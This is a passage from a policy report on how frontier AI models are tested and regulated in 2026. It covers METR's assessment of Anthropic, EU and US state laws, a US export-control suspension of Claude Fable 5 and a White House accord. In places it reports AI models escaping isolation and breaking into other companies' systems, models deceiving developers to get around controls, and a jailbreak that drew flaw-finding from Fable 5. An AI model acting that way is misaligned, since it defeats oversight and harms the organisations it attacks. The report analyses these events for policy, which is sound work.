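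Anthropic had also planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but it dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This may have been worse than the redactions, because at least one outsider has seen redacted evidence and can describe it in general terms, while a cancelled check leaves only the company's own account.

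The October terms might have allowed METR to publish more, because they restrict redactions to categories agreed in advance. How much more depends on how broadly Anthropic defines those categories. They already include details of model architecture, and the company also considers computing and training information commercially sensitive.

### Independence, staff and computing power

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can act as a check on Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step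 aside.

The essay appeared in September, a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. That change addresses part of the criticism, but the social ties remain. Anthropic compares the embedded team to bank examiners. Unlike a bank, though, it can choose to end the arrangement, which is voluntary.

METR took some precautions against conflicts of interest in the November assessment. It accepted no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also criticised redactions, despite warning that doing so could affect its future access to companies, which is good evidence of its independence in this case. But readers cannot know what criticism an evaluator in the same position might leave out.

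The shortage of staff is easier to measure. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They had to understand a leading AI company's research well enough to disagree with its experts. The team Anthropic announced in October has six people. Other developers need evaluators with the same skills, and AI companies hire from the same small group, as the job offer showed.

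People also cannot read everything that AI agents produce. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged. At one minute each, reading those would take a person more than 75 years of full-time work. An evaluator therefore has to use AI for much of the reading, which takes a lot of computing power. An evaluator that uses Claude to look for misbehaviour by Claude also has to consider whether the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the model under review.

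Much of this computing power comes from the developers. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment, mostly for analysing data. METR has received similar help from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Free computing creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee, because the evaluator cannot spend it on salaries, but it still lets the developer influence how much testing is possible.

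Compute limits can also affect the results. UK AISI's network tests of GPT-5.5 had limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. An attempt that reaches the limit before the model breaks in counts as a failure, even if a well-funded attacker could have let it continue. Developers can afford to let attempts run longer, as OpenAI did in its own tests of Astra.

Access and money do not guarantee a good test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important too. METR's November assessment would be hard for anyone else to repeat because it relied on private interviews and data from one eleven-week period, and another team would need Anthropic's permission to see the same evidence.

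## What do the EU, US states and other jurisdictions require by law?

METR has access to Anthropic through an agreement with the company, and most outside testing of frontier models also depends on agreements with developers. Some frontier developers are now regulated by law, but the requirements differ. The EU requires developers to test their most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the tests they chose to run. China requires an assessment before launch, mainly to check for forbidden content rather than help with weapons.

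### A duty to test or a duty to disclose

If the law requires only disclosure, a developer can release a new model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, as long as it honestly reports what little testing it did. Readers then know that the test is missing, but neither they nor the developer know how dangerous the model is. A law that required the test would make the release illegal.

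A disclosure law can still lead to more testing, because a company may not want to admit that it skipped a test its competitors ran. The US state laws also make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, so the developer writes much of the rule it must follow. A developer that promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial before every major release must do so, but one that promises only to "consider" a trial has to do very little.

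Laws on outside testing differ in the same way. They can require a developer to have outsiders test its models, or only to report whether it did.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider take part? | What it must publish or report | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes for companies that signed the Code, with two exceptions | Full report to the regulator, public summary where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
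| California | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Only as its own framework promises | No | Framework, report at release, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | Same as California | Only as its own framework promises | No | Framework, report at release, incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
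| Illinois | Same as California | Only as its own framework promises | Yes, for a yearly audit of compliance | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| China | Public AI services that can influence public opinion | Yes, mainly for content | The regulator reviews the assessment | Filing with the regulator | Set by other laws; can include suspension | August 2023 |
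| South Korea | Models above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Yes, a risk assessment | No | Results to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| Japan | Businesses that develop or use AI | No | No | Cooperation with the government | None | September 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also add models trained with less computation, and a developer can argue that its model does not belong. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so it also covers small companies with large models.

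Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers of open-weight models at this level have the same duties. However, the Act does not list the tests or set a score that would block a release, and it lets developers do the testing themselves.

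These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce them for the first year. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026, even though the EU had just delayed other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the law postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules concern particular uses of AI, such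 as hiring. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for the largest general-purpose models kept their original dates.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. OpenAI, for example, would answer to the AI Office for both ChatGPT and the model behind it, instead of to a different national authority in each country.

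Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, while California could recover at most $1 million from it for one violation.

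The power to test a model matters more than the size of the fine. The Commission can examine a model even if the developer objects, and none of the three US state laws includes a similar power.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties into steps companies can follow. A developer that does not sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

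Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to run their own tests and bring in qualified independent evaluators. Of these laws and codes, this one comes closest to a general requirement for outside testing of dangerous capabilities, but it has two exceptions.

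One exception applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already been through the full process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would make it more dangerous. This is sensible for a minor update, since repeating every outside test would take evaluators' time for little benefit. But the developer makes the comparison, and the exception lets it skip the outside testing that would show whether the comparison was right.

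The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers could often use this exception as an excuse, because qualified evaluators are scarce. But without it, a shortage of evaluators could block a release that was otherwise safe. How strictly the AI Office checks that searches were genuine will affect how much outside testing is done under the Code.

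More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed either. Meta must still test any model above the threshold that it puts on the EU market, but it has not made the Code's commitment to use outside evaluators.

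A signatory gives the AI Office a detailed report on its model by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has supplied an interim version. It publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the public can see much less than the regulator. For instance, Mistral has published no dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. If that model is above the EU threshold, the AI Office should have received a report on it that outsiders cannot read.

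Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health or property.

### California's SB 53

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only one of the three state laws in force. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

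These companies must publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside testers, security against theft and the risks of internal use. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card containing this information meets this requirement.

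"The extent" can be zero, so on a plain reading of the law, a company whose framework does not firmly promise outside testing could use none, say so in its report and still comply.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The law does not specifically address manipulation, which the EU Code lists as one of its four main risks.

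Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties under SB 53. They must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to publish a framework or risk assessments. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small company with a dangerous model could break its duties without risking a fine under SB 53.

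California's law is more explicit than the EU's about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the office may learn about a model long before the public does. But the word "any" also limits this duty, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise unless it promised one in its framework.

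Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act, SB 53, "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It contrasts the act with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have banned some releases, required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

The criticism is right about what the law leaves out, but it goes a little too far. Developers must publish results as well as intentions, and the state attorney general can sue a company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. However, a company can rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification. This is still an improvement on the earlier practice of changing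 a framework with little explanation.

### "Trust but verify" in practice

California's "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor. The state lets companies choose their own safety practices because they know most about their models, but it also needs some way to check their claims.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a more recent Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how to put this into practice. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. It also identifies decisions that California has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the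 Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

So far, SB 53 does more to make developers' published results trustworthy than to help the state verify them. It protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can act on what they reveal. But unlike EU law, which lets the Commission test a model, it gives no agency a specific power to inspect a model, order a test or bring in an outside evaluator, even when officials doubt a published result.

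Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not apply to the July 2026 hack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A cyberattack without human oversight counts if it causes damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can therefore escape its isolation and break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it.

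Lawmakers had narrowed the definition late in the process, limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Their amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Under a narrow definition that requires reports only after serious harm, officials may hear about a fault too late. An escape that hurts nobody can still reveal a fault that would be disastrous in a more capable model. A narrow definition does spare the state's limited staff from reading many minor reports, because every developer that tests agents will see some of them try to get around a restriction. Ziosi and the other contributors conclude that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

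It can also be hard to tell which companies the law covers. Developers often keep secret how much computing power they use in training, so outsiders may not know whether a model has passed 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering among other things whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

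California has begun to build the missing system of outside checks with two more laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and that SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January.

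Legislators weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have given developers of certified models some protection in court by having judges presume that they had taken reasonable care. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law includes neither provision. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the process for choosing and regulating the assessors.

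BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of the commission and of plans for minimum standards. It noted in its letter that under the amended bill, no developer has to hire an assessor or undergo an audit to operate in California. It still opposed a single-state framework as premature. By contrast, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards "more required or expected audits". Developers can still decline an outside assessment for now, but her description seems fair, because a state can hardly require audits before it has decided who is qualified to do them.

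### New York's RAISE Act

Amendments have made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act very similar to California's SB 53, although the New York law was meant to be different. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

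The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law in its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. This gives New York a better basis for rejecting a vague framework, although a court may have to decide how much detail is enough.

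New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days from discovery. The 72 hours begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal investigation does not extend the deadline. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both also define an incident the same way, so New York would receive a faster report of a disaster but probably no report of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

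The biggest practical difference may be the regulator. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules, including extra reporting requirements, so the state could make its requirements stricter without passing another law. Large developers must register with the office, identify their main owners and share its running costs. The office will publish a list of registered developers, which should make it easier to see who accepts that the law covers them. New York still does not require an outside test or audit.

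### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need not have a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. No developer has yet gone through an audit under the law, so its value can only be judged from its text.

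The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has strong rules on auditors' independence. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. It will also have a legal right to access everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents that the company published. METR had to negotiate for this kind of access.

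The developer can still control the conditions of the audit. It may require auditors to work on its premises, forbid them to copy material and restrict their notes. These limits could protect trade secrets without doing much harm or make it hard for an auditor to check a complicated result, depending largely on how the developer uses them.

The audit examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, reports and public statements. The auditor must describe any important departures, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest, but does not have to test the model or judge whether the developer's thresholds are safe. For example, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had carried out the staff survey that METR criticised without considering whether the survey supported Anthropic's conclusion.

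Compliance audits are still useful because outsiders without access to a company's records usually cannot check compliance. If auditors keep reporting that a company follows its framework, critics can concentrate on whether the framework is any good.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The law does not explicitly give the auditor a right to comment on the redactions, though METR's latest agreement with Anthropic gives METR that right.

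A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a leading developer, and one might choose to pay the fine rather than risk an embarrassing report. It would then have to explain publicly why it had broken the law, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

### Three state laws and a possible federal override

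Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups the laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

One well-written framework and system card could satisfy the publication requirements of California, New York and Illinois. Where the laws differ, a company will probably find it easiest to follow the strictest. From 2027, a company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours would have little reason to wait another 12 days to tell California. From 2028, an audit carried out for Illinois will also show how the company behaves elsewhere. But the shared standard requires only disclosure, so it does not guarantee that developers run the same tests or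 that their tests are good.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws but has not yet overridden these three. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

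Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft of the federal Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft in Congress by early December 2026. If Congress passed it as written, lawyers would probably argue over which parts of each state law concern a model's development and which concern its release or a company's honesty with the public.

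Companies have a reasonable case for a single federal law, since fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. But the three existing state laws are similar, which weakens the argument that they impose conflicting burdens. A federal law that overrode them would also remove Illinois's audit requirement unless Congress replaced it.

California and New York can let developers meet a suitable federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own. Illinois allows federal rules to replace its whole act, but only if they also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

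### China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots, and the regulator reviews the assessment before the service launches. The rules do not apply to research that a company does not offer to the public.

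This gives Chinese officials more control over a launch than any US state has. However, the assessment focuses on what a chatbot tells its users. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The provider tests the chatbot on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

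TC260-003 became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow it because officials use it.

None of this would show whether a model could find unknown software flaws or guide someone through making a pathogen. A chatbot could refuse every forbidden political question and still be very good at both. This helps explain how DeepSeek and Alibaba can operate under a system of strict pre-launch approval yet have blank rows in the Future of Life Institute's table of dangerous-capability tests.

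China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But it is guidance and does not oblige developers to run a particular test. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no detailed duties for frontier developers.

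### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Unlike any of the US state laws, the act requires a risk assessment regardless of what a company has promised. It does not require an outside evaluator.

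Under South Korea's law, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A fine of that size would hardly affect a frontier developer's budget, so the ministry will have to rely mainly on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

Japan chose not to include penalties in its AI Promotion Act, which has been fully in force since September 2025. Under the Act, businesses should cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. The Act does not require developers to test models before release or to publish the results of any tests they run.

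## What can national governments test before release?

American and British officials test frontier models before release mainly because developers invite them to. The invitation does not let them stop a release, even if they find that the model is dangerous. Officials with legal power over a product may be able to halt it without testing it. EU law gives the European Commission the power both to test the largest models and to halt them. In the United States these powers are separate, and the government used both in June 2026. President Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme, and ten days later the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5.

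### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of the order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

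1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
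4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Officials can get access up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners. That release precedes the public launch, so officials could see a model well over a month before ordinary users do. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered officials a single weekend would still comply with the order.

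The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model. The 2023 White House pledges included biological and chemical risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

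Secrecy keeps the test questions out of models' training data and away from attackers. The government also has knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI has argued that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence, its weapons expertise or its secure computing facilities. However, the order does not call for officials to publish their assessments, though it lets them share these with developers "as appropriate". Outsiders may therefore never learn which models crossed the threshold, or whether the NSA applied it equally to every company.

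A developer can skip all four steps and still release its model. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves federal departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

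The agencies finished the framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official described it as complete in early August, with talks on the next steps under way. Evidence about which companies are participating is limited. Goryachev lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants on a personal blog. Even if the list is right, a company can join the scheme without submitting every model or allowing the full 30 days.

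### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, US officials, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the US government had approved the release. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected partners.

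At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

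Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

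If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

Lutnick's letter raised a different worry, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problems with its release.

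On the public evidence, a worldwide suspension looks out of proportion to what the researchers found. Amazon's method did not, by Anthropic's account, expose abilities that Haiku 4.5 lacks, and no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. There is still a reasonable argument for worrying about even a minor bypass, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and a better bypass of Fable's safeguards could expose abilities beyond those of Haiku 4.5.

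The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Without published criteria for the suspension, outsiders cannot tell whether the dispute influenced the decision.

### Can export law stop a release?

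The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter to Anthropic as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

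Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain a product.

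Both grounds depend on treating use of the model as an export, which is doubtful. Someone in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but no copy of the model, which stays on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department does not yet have that power.

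The department could argue that the answers themselves are exports, since users receive them. Harvard Law Review finds that this argument does not fit the letter, which put the licence requirement on the two models and did not identify any controlled answers. The military-intelligence regulation is also an awkward basis for a worldwide ban, because it concerns specific countries, including China and Russia.

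Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the 2018 act's consultation and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether officials had judged other companies' models by the same standard. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive cancelled.

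Even if the courts accepted this use of export law, it would be a poor substitute for a power to block dangerous releases. It applies to foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans, who can also misuse a model. It worked quickly on Fable 5 because Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls. A similar letter could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

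The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could disrupt research on a model before the company had offered it to anyone outside. None of the three US state laws on frontier models gives officials that much influence over internal use.

### How the government lifted the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He therefore restored access first to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the aim is to help known defenders before the public.

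The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, its assessment weakens the case for suspending the model.

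According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter ending the controls recorded that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It did not define what would count as a breach, or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

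In its own list of commitments, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. This commitment is broader than the scheme in the June order, which covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. But Anthropic announced it on the day the government restored its product, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would offer without pressure.

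Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were always grounds for recalling a model, almost every new release would be halted, because no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. That objection is convincing, and a workable rule would have to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, which the industry had no agreed way to do.

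After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work.

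Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed, called the arrangement a "short-term step" and shared the partners' identities with officials. This was formally a request, but OpenAI received it while two of its main competitor's models were under export controls. Spencer Fane concludes that such directives make the voluntary framework coercive in practice, and OpenAI's decision is consistent with that conclusion.

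### The White House Accord

The next federal initiative relied on companies to monitor themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord's four layers of checks. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that independently checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The controls should apply during training as well as use, and should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and the danger that a model breaks into systems in unintended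 ways. This range is broader than that of Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber abilities.

Meta, one of the companies the Accord applies to, largely wrote it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the idea and circulated a draft, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support. Industry authorship may help explain why leading rivals signed so quickly and why the Accord had no penalties and, at first, no timetable.

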